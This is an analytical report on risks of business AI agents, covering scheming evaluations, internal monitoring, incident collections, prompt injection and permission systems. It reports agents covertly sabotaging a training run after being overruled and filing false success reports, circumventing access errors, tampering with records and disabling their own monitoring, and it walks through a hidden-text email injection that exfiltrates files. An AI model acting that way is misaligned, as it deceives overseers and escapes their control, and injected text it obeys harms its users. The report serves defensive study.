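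A perfect score also means less if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results for these scenarios from the system card for Haiku 4.5, its report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card, as quoted by Willison, the model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. A perfect score on this test is therefore evidence that the vendor has dealt with one well-known failure.

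### Newer scenarios that allowed a refusal

The objection about forced choices applies less to the 2026 scenarios from Lynch and colleagues, because the agents could refuse or object openly. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project at a fictional version of its developer. It objected to a planned training run, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the run's key data with zeros, so that the run appeared to succeed but changed nothing, and posted a routine success report. It admitted this only when the lead asked direct questions.

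Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never hid any interference in a combined 200 runs, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

The hidden cases fit the definition of scheming well, because the agent had a goal of its own, could have refused, and concealed what it did. But in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on this model. The dispute was about changing an AI model's ability to report on itself, an issue that an agent handling accounts payable is unlikely to face.

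In another scenario, closer to ordinary business, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to send investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hasn't approved, and later to remove a $35,000 payment to the founder from the records. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in all 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 acted without the founder's knowledge, in one case warning the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

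The agent that tampered with the records wasn't scheming, because it was doing what its user wanted. For a company, an employee who uses an agent to falsify accounts is a more familiar danger than an agent with secret plans. Existing protections against fraud, such as accounting records that nobody can change without leaving a trace, also work when an agent makes the change.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

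Invented scenarios can't show how often agents scheme during normal work. The best published evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which monitors the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as of March 2026. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. It assigns a severity level and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers.

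The system covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

In one of the real cases, an agent got an "Access is denied" error. It tried several ways around the restriction, and split up a suspicious piece of code so that no single step looked wrong. Eventually it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made such incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

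OpenAI's setting resembles a company deployment more than most safety research does. The users were employees doing real work, and the agents had access to real company systems. In one respect, the setting was riskier than most, because the agents could read the code behind some of their own safeguards and sometimes try to change it.

Other differences favour OpenAI. Its monitor has access to the agents' full reasoning, which many vendors don't give to customers, and it has dedicated teams to investigate alerts. Its staff also know more than most users about how agents fail. All the sessions involved coding, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that answer customers or approve refunds.

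If OpenAI monitored 20 million sessions, an illustrative figure at the low end of "tens of millions", 1,000 moderate alerts would be one per 20,000 sessions, or 0.005%. Transluce found that agents had severely oversold their work in 1.8% of shared coding sessions. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what each monitor counts, so OpenAI's low alert rate doesn't mean that its agents' reports were almost always accurate.

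### What zero events can rule out

Seeing no scheming in many sessions puts a ceiling on how common it can be. If each session has a chance *p* of scheming, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *N* sessions is:

(1 − p)^N

The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that would make the chance of seeing no cases 5%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. For large *N*, the bound is approximately 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

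With 20 million sessions and a perfect monitor, the bound is 3/20,000,000, or 1.5 cases in ten million sessions. A company with 20,000 sessions a year should expect at most 0.003 cases a year, or about one every 330 years. A large bank with 5 million sessions a year could expect up to 0.75 cases a year.

The bound weakens if the monitor misses cases. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(d × N):

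| Share of cases the monitor catches | Upper bound per ten million sessions | Cases a year at 20,000 sessions | Cases a year at 5 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 15 | 0.03 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 150 | 0.3 | 75 |

The upper bound is fairly low for the smaller company even if the monitor is poor, but whether the result reassures the bank depends on how good the monitor is. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. It also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test was easier in several respects than real use. The monitor would probably catch clumsy scheming. But if it can't detect some careful form of scheming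 at all, *d* is zero for that form, and no number of sessions without a flag can establish an upper bound for it.

A search can also miss cases by leaving out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out a set of tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

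Finding all four known cases is a good sign but a weak test, since a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. OpenAI also does not monitor less than 0.1% of its traffic, mainly from custom or local setups. In the example, that could be nearly 20,000 sessions, about as many as the smaller company runs in a year. Unusual behaviour may be most likely in custom setups.

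The calculation also assumes that a company's sessions resemble OpenAI's. A model that schemes only in situations that never arise at OpenAI would go undetected through five months of monitoring there. Each new model requires a new count, because the earlier sessions came from its predecessors.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR instead collected the worst cases it could find. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* charts 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each for overreach and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection.

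Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

These cases aren't necessarily scheming, even though a high share of them involve deception. An agent that cheats on a test and hides the cheating scores on both scales, but it is still trying to pass the test. METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the chart doesn't include the blackmail tests.

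Readers can't estimate a rate of incidents from the chart either. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and only three from OpenAI's, which may reflect how much each company publishes. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

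Later events have weakened the reassuring part of METR's result. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). AISI has also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. METR's conclusion is therefore most reliable for companies that keep their logs and alerts in a system the agent has no permission to change.

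### Threats that need a developer's systems

Some frontier threat models depend on things a customer doesn't have. The clearest example is an agent that copies its own weights to an outside server. A vendor agent's weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud provider. The customer's systems only exchange data with those computers, so an agent working in those systems can't reach its weights, whatever its goals are.

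An agent can sabotage the next model only if it has access to that model's training data, code or graders. It can sandbag safety research, or deliberately do it poorly, only if someone assigns it that research. Agents get this access and these assignments inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when Anthropic does.

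Anthropic judges that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm from internal use, but only "somewhat likely" to do so for external use.

A customer can take on some of a developer's risks by doing similar work. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers holds the weights, so they could be stolen from it. That matters little if anyone can download the same file, but it matters more if the company has trained the model further on confidential data. A company that uses one model to grade training examples for another faces a smaller version of the problem in the labelling experiment, where the grader changed its answers to influence the result.

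Businesses could also face a smaller version of a rogue deployment. An agent with broad rights over a cloud account could start more agents through a vendor's ordinary paid service, without access to the model's weights. The extra agents would show up in the company's usage records and bills, so spending limits and alerts for new services are sensible precautions.

A risk that begins inside a developer may spread to its customers. If an agent planted a hidden behaviour in the next model, customers would receive it as a routine update. The permissions they set could limit what the altered model reached, but they would have little chance of discovering the cause of its behaviour. This risk is hypothetical for now, and developers have to guard against it on their customers' behalf.

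### How one flaw could reach many customers

An ordinary training mistake can cause a shared failure, just as sabotage can. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that was too eager to agree with users, and soon began to withdraw it. According to FXStreet (2025), some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it had responded well. The company later partly blamed a new training reward based on user feedback.

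That mistake affected a chatbot, and excessive flattery is easier to undo than a deleted file. But an agent update would reach customers the same way, and testing before release doesn't catch everything. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed some of the ways its long-running model failed, and the company found these failures only by letting staff use the model.

The danger of a shared flaw is hard to see from inside one company, because the company's own risk is the same whether it fails alone or with others. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a serious agent failure. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one in a typical year, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If the failures all come from a single flaw in a common model, all 1,000 companies will fail together in one year out of 100, and none will fail in the other 99.

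Less help is available when the same fault hits many businesses at once. PocketOS got its data back in about three days because its hosting company could give the case special attention. A host with hundreds of such requests in one afternoon would take much longer. Competitors that might normally take over urgent work could be dealing with the same fault.

Buying from two vendors helps only if their products run on different models. PocketOS's agent was a Cursor product running an Anthropic model, and other vendors build on the same models. Even different models from one developer can share a weakness. In the labelling experiment, all five Claude models tested gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls when the correct one would have discouraged refusals, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other developers. The transcripts covered subjects that Claude models often treat as morally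 important, so the result doesn't show that the other models are better graders in general. But it suggests that a company using one Claude model to check another could get the same error twice.

A company can reduce its exposure by trying a new model on a small part of its work for a week or two before switching fully, if the vendor keeps the old version available that long. The trial won't catch a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. For work that can't stop, such as payroll or customer bookings, the company also needs a way to continue without the agent, and staff who have practised that method.

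## Prompt injection and other attacks through an agent's inputs

An agent with no goals of its own can still act against the company using it if an outsider supplies the goal. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the company's network, and may need to know only the address of an inbox the agent reads.

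### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

*AutoPI* (2026), which presents a way to test agents against these attacks, divides a model's input into three parts. The system prompt contains standing instructions, the user's message contains the request, and the rest is data, such as documents, web pages, tool results and stored memories. The model should obey the system prompt and the user's message, but not any instructions that appear in the data.

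However, the harness joins all three into one sequence of text before the model processes it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give instructions more authority than data, but nothing in the model's design enforces this. The model processes every word with the same calculations, whoever wrote it, and any word can affect what it outputs next. Language models lack the strict separation between instructions and data that older software can provide. For example, when a web shop looks up a customer's name, it can pass the name to the database in a slot whose contents the database never runs as a command.

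Telling the model to ignore everything in the data wouldn't work either, because an agent that handles invoices, for example, has to act on the due dates and bank details in them. Much business text also consists of requests, such as a customer asking for delivery to a new address. Whether the agent should act on a request depends on who wrote it, what the user wanted and what the company allows, and the agent may not be able to determine any of these from the text.

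### An attack on an email assistant

Suppose a sales manager has an AI assistant that summarises new email each morning and can also search the company's shared files and send messages. A member of the company's security team tests it by emailing the manager from a private account. The email contains an ordinary question about opening hours, followed by a request for a copy of the office seating plan, written in white text on a white background.

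The next morning, the manager asks for the usual summary. The harness fetches the email, including the text that the manager can't see, and passes it to the model. If the attack works, the model requests a file search for the seating plan, and the harness runs it because the assistant has permission to search files. The model then requests an email to the tester with the plan attached, and the harness sends it. Finally, the model writes a normal summary of the inbox, so the manager may never notice the attack.

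The seating plan could leak only because the assistant had all three of untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. The last of these is the easiest to overlook, because it doesn't have to be an email. Zhang and Jiang cite a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot put sensitive data into the web address of an image. When the victim's browser loads the image, it sends the address, including the data, to whoever runs the server.

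An attacker who wants to cause damage needs less, because planted text only has to reach an agent with a suitable tool, such as one that can redirect a payment or delete a file. Some attacks don't need a tool at all. One AgentDojo task plants advertising in a hotel description to influence what the agent recommends, so a filter on the agent's actions has nothing to block. Planted text can also keep affecting an agent after the session in which the agent read it. Zhang and Jiang describe attacks on AutoGPT, an early agent, in which false entries in its memory made it work for the attacker in later sessions, so deleting the original message would not end such an attack.

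### A danger from outside the agent

Frontier threat models for misalignment treat the agent itself as the source of danger, so developers look for hidden goals and try to train them away. But an honest, obedient agent with no bad goals can still be easy to attack through prompt injection, because it is trying to be helpful and is wrong about whose request it is following.

Attackers also choose when and how to attack, so past experience is a poor guide. Millions of sessions without a successful injection may only mean that few people have tried, whereas the same number without scheming puts an upper limit on how often a model schemes in similar sessions. Once an attack works, it is easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

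In the earlier formula for expected harm, the chance of an attempt now has two parts:

Chance of an attempt = share of runs with planted text × chance that the model follows it

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company runs an agent 20,000 times a year and one run in 2,000 contains planted instructions. That makes ten attacks a year. A model that follows the instructions in 1% of attacks would attempt something harmful about once in ten years, while one that follows them in half would do so five times a year.

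Business agents usually encounter planted text in a larger share of their runs than isolated lab agents do. An agent in a closed test mostly reads files that the testers prepared, while a business agent may spend all day reading customer emails, job applications and web pages, which anyone can write. In *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, RK (2026) adds that business systems now write to databases and trigger other automated steps, sometimes with no person involved. Some models are much easier to fool than others, so RK goes too far in concluding that the model is rarely the weak point. But the surrounding workflow does determine who can reach the model and what a successful attack can do.

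Even an isolated lab agent can read untrusted text, as OpenAI's test agents did when they acted on one another's notes.

### Demonstrations in business products

Most of the well-known cases are researchers' demonstrations. In their abstract, Zhang and Jiang call the Slack and Microsoft calendar cases "real-world incidents", but the details they give describe security research. The firm PromptArmor disclosed the Slack weakness in August 2024, and Zenity demonstrated the calendar attack in January of that year. Zhang and Jiang don't report that criminals used either attack.

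Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes EchoLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as zero-click. The victim doesn't have to click on anything, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected.

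Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, works with customer records that often contain text from outside the company. In September 2025, the security firm Noma Security showed that text entered in a public web form could make an Agentforce agent leak customer data, and Salesforce closed that route. The security vendor Reco later tested Claude Fable 5 in a simulated Agentforce system by putting a fake internal note in a potential customer's record. The model had been instructed to treat such records as data and to flag any that contained orders, but it followed the note and looked up deals with a different company. Reco sells protection against such problems, and its example shows that they can occur but doesn't measure how often they do.

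Coding agents that use GitHub have a similar problem, because anyone can post a bug report on a public project. In May 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a planted report could lead an agent using GitHub's official connector to copy information from a user's private projects into a public one.

None of these cases is a confirmed loss to a criminal. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim could easily miss a theft in which the agent had permission for every step. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools to attack agents through indirect prompt injection.

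### What the Owner-Harm results can support

Many companies will want a filter that catches the agent's harmful actions. The one Zhang and Jiang tested had a perfect score on AgentHarm, but with fixed rules alone it stopped only one of the 27 injection attacks on AgentDojo (3.7%). Adding a language model to analyze what each action meant raised this to four (14.8%).

The three extra attacks caught were attempts to send passport details to an outsider, send bank account numbers to an outsider, and make a batch of payments. The full filter still stopped only 1 of 10 financial attacks and none of the 3 aimed at credentials, but it interfered with only 2 of 97 legitimate tasks.

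With only 27 attacks, each one caught changes the score by 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the fixed rules, 0.7% to 18.3%, overlaps with the full filter's, so the benefit of adding the language model could be quite different on another set of attacks. The gap between the two benchmarks is too large to be chance, but the perfect score on AgentHarm overstates performance because the fixed rules were built for some of the material in that benchmark.

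Zhang and Jiang also tried a general-purpose language model as an alternative, and it caught 59% of the AgentDojo attacks. This test was easier than real use because they showed the model a description of the attacker's goal instead of the action the agent was about to take. In real use, a filter might see only a payment of a plausible amount to a plausible name. The model also wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless scenarios on AgentHarm, a rate that would cause many false alarms in an office.

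The filter might catch more attacks if it could check the payment against the user's original request. In a pilot with 12 AgentDojo tasks, adding the request as plain text lowered the detection rate to 8.3%, or one attack, though the sample is too small to show that the idea fails. Zhang and Jiang estimate that a filter built to compare the request with the action could stop 40–60% of the attacks, but they haven't tested one.

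The comparison supports only the conclusion that a perfect score on a misuse benchmark is not evidence of protection against injection. It doesn't give a failure rate for business agents. The test counted how many of the 27 attacks one filter blocked, leaving out any resistance from the agent's own model, and nobody adapted the attacks to beat the filter.

### How well current models resist

The models themselves have become much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed results. The extra safeguards in the table include probes, which check incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

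| Test of Fable 5.1 | What the rate counts | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of known attacks | At least one success in 15 tries | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, older adaptive attacker | Share of all attempts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | Share of all attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen, adaptive attacker | Share of all attempts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
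| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | Share of all attempts | 2.64% | 0% |

The fixed set contains 1,804 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected from public competitions. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The choice of model therefore matters a lot, at least against known attacks.

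A fixed set of attacks can still make a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries on Gray Swan's test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The September card put the rate at 4.8%, though Opus 5 probably hadn't become weaker. Between the two reports, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and slightly changed the test setup.

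An adaptive attacker is a harder test because it uses a model's responses to improve its next attempt. Fable 5.1 had looked safe in coding on the fixed set, with a 0.3% attack success rate after 15 tries. In a harder coding test, an automated adaptive attacker from Gray Swan had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in more than half of its attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the probes on, it still succeeded at least once in 36.

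Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it would face, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. This is a fair objection to using 12.80% as an estimate for an ordinary company, but it is weaker for widely used products, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private.

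The coding results also suggest that a filter meant to stop users from misusing the model made the product easier for outsiders to attack. When Fable 5.1's filter for dangerous cyber requests is triggered, the product passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The planted text that triggered the filter may also have been the most effective, so these numbers don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all of it.

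The browser result is the most encouraging for office use. With auto mode on, which combines the probes with a filter on the agent's actions, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 test environments. By the rule of three, the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as 2.7%. Anthropic also developed these attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do by developing attacks against Fable 5.1 itself.

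Repeated attacks can succeed even when a single attempt usually fails. VentureBeat reports that an attacker's chance of getting past Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would be almost certain, so some scenarios were apparently much harder to break than others.

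### Tests of separate defences

Researchers have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in separate defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten of them with attacks that a language model improved over a few tries. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Some of the other defences did protect against attacks, especially those that control the whole system around the model.

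*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that applies fixed rules to the agent's actions from outside the model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-made attack designed to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is promising, but one unsuccessful attack design is weak evidence of what a better-funded attacker could find. According to the paper, adaptive attacks had earlier succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences of the more common type, which rely on the model or a filter to recognise malicious text.

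*INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models during long tasks and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. The models rarely refused the planted instructions openly, so users often would have seen no warning. Filters designed for chat conversations worked poorly. Stricter instructions to the agent were the most effective single defence tested, but their effect on ordinary work varied between models.

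### Whether developers expect to solve it

OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic calls preventing it one of its highest priorities for agents, and warns that good results on fixed tests can create a false sense of security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5, but its system card says only that it did at least as well on every injection test reported.

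Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Opus 4.6, in which 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that developers' training is working, but still advises against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. That advice seems right, because the failures show that the assistant was hard to fool with the methods people tried, and an attacker needs only one new method that works. A company therefore also has to restrict the agent's access rights to limit the damage from a successful injection.

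### Do frontier threat models give it too little weight?

Developers give prompt injection less attention in their safety frameworks than an ordinary business should. Prompt injection isn't one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's framework, and a stolen customer list or a redirected payment would fall far below its threshold for severe harm. A buyer who learned about agent risk from these documents would worry about the agent's hidden motives before considering that an attacker could email it malicious instructions.

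Developers can reply that a policy on catastrophic risks isn't meant to cover every product risk, and that they test for injection and publish the results elsewhere. The evidence supports them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card reports injection success rates for several kinds of work, with and without safeguards, including results unfavourable to its own products. According to Willison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on injection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers another in Anthropic's November card. The security industry also has plenty of tests, although some come from firms with a commercial interest. In *FrontierBreach*, for example, PromptArmor claims the leading attack success rates on models from every provider, in tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

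Developers take prompt injection seriously as a product problem, so the fairest criticism is that it gets less public attention than scheming. How much they disclose about it also varies. For a company whose agents read outside email, the pages on prompt injection in a system card are more useful than an entire frontier safety framework.

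## Permissions, approvals and credentials

A planted instruction or a wrong guess can do only as much harm as the agent's access allows. Credentials, such as keys and tokens, determine which systems accept the agent's commands. Approvals determine which commands the harness sends. An approval helps only if a person or a program judges the command correctly, whereas an agent whose key doesn't permit deleting a file can't delete it even if the deletion is wrongly approved.

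### Whose authority the agent uses

In the invoice example, the accounts clerk's agent could work with the clerk's permissions, through an account that several agents share, or under its own identity.

An agent with a clerk's access rights can do everything the clerk can, including things the clerk would never do while answering a supplier. If the clerk can change bank details, the agent could change them after misreading an email, and the accounting system would record the change as the clerk's.

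Companies often grant such rights without deciding to. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how every command an agent runs can use whatever keys and network access its machine already has. Goel, who works at Microsoft, tested this with a simple agent running on GPT-5.1. Without protections, the agent reached secrets stored on its machine in all ten runs. In four of ten other runs, it used the command line for a job that needed only tools for reading and writing files. Goel built the scenarios to bring out these risks, so the rates don't apply to real companies. But simple measures, such as removing the secrets from the machine, made unsafe behaviour much less common.

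A shared account can give the agent more rights than the person using it. Goel's example is a company-wide assistant that works with the company's credentials. An employee who can't open a code repository can ask the assistant for the code, and so can a criminal who has taken over the employee's account. Even with no attacker involved, the assistant might quote a salary file to the wrong colleague because it can read the file.

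A company can instead create an account for one agent, with a list of permitted operations. Investigators can then see what the agent did, and the company can switch it off without locking anyone out. But if fifty people with different jobs use the agent, its account needs enough rights for all of them, and the agent can again show someone a file they shouldn't see. Goel discusses one remedy, an on-behalf-of token, which lets the agent act for one user without exceeding that user's rights. A separate account combined with these tokens is probably best for most business agents, although issuing and managing the tokens takes extra work.

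Agents can also gain rights indirectly. A sandboxed coding agent may be able to start a deployment pipeline, the automated process that puts new code into use. The pipeline has production credentials, so the agent can change live systems by editing a script that the pipeline runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a related case at the company. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

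### How three coding products limit their agents

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of protection in Codex, a sandbox and an approval policy that determines when Codex must ask before acting outside the sandbox. By default, commands Codex runs on a user's computer can write only to the current workspace and can't use the network. In the cloud version, the keys a company configures are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't misuse them.

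Claude Code relies more on reviewing individual actions, with a sandbox as an optional addition. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, from one in which Claude must ask before doing anything except reading to one that lets it do everything. In current versions, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Runs started by a script begin in manual mode. Since nobody may be there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval in these runs unless the company has arranged approval in advance.

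Qwen Code, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also has a model that reviews actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared all three products. In its setup, Qwen Code's reviewer checked every shell command, while Codex's reviewer checked only those that needed approval.

Buyers shouldn't compare these products by the names of their settings. Codex's "Auto" preset still asks the user for approval before the agent acts outside the workspace, while in Claude Code's "auto" mode, a model usually decides whether to approve such actions.

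### From asking every time to no checks

In the strictest common mode, a person must approve almost every action that could change something. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these approval prompts. By August, the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic's comparison is a little more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. But people can reject a plan for many reasons besides safety.

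A user or administrator can reduce the number of approval prompts by setting rules for which actions the agent may always take, must ask about, or may never take. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule applies in every mode, even the one that skips other checks. An instruction in the chat is less reliable. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewing model treats this as a limit, but the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

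People often write permission rules that are too broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether those percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same habit among a sizable minority of its own staff.

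Claude Code can use a classifier model, instead of the user, to approve the agent's actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so a persuasive excuse or a planted instruction can't influence it directly. A fast filter passes most actions, and the classifier reasons about the rest. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. The reasoning step cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

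Codex's version, Auto-review, reviews only requests that would otherwise go to a person. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

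The last option is to run without checks, which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated containers or virtual machines. Even so, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started this way, according to figures Anthropic published in August. The share may have fallen since auto mode became the default.

### People and a classifier reviewing the same commands

Before changing the default, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

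The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but the gap could be smaller at work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't harm anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and could have assumed the study's commands were safe. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

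People did much better in a study with different prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride or reading bank records. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of these.

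The prompts described each action in plain language, and the exercise took only a few minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad command in a thousand. The contrast with 13.6% suggests that people can be useful reviewers if they get few prompts and understand them.

Yan's other results are less encouraging. A second group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. For a third group, a model handled routine actions and sent all seven cases of overreach to the participants. They approved 46% of them, so a classifier that spots a problem can still fail to prevent it if its only response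 is to ask a person.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes production changes. The harm ratings also came from a model.

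### Why the classifier's miss rates differ so much

The 17% miss rate in Anthropic's early tests came from only 52 real cases of overreach, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

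The first independent test found a far higher rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files, and deliberately left unclear which jobs or files it could touch. Claude Code let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Yang and colleagues later repeated the tasks with newer versions and two other products.

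| Test of Claude Code | What counted as dangerous | Number of dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, staff sessions | Overreach that someone had refused or flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions outside a scope the request left unclear | Part of 253 actions | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | The same kind of action | 24 | 54% |
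| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | The same 24 actions | 24 | 8% |

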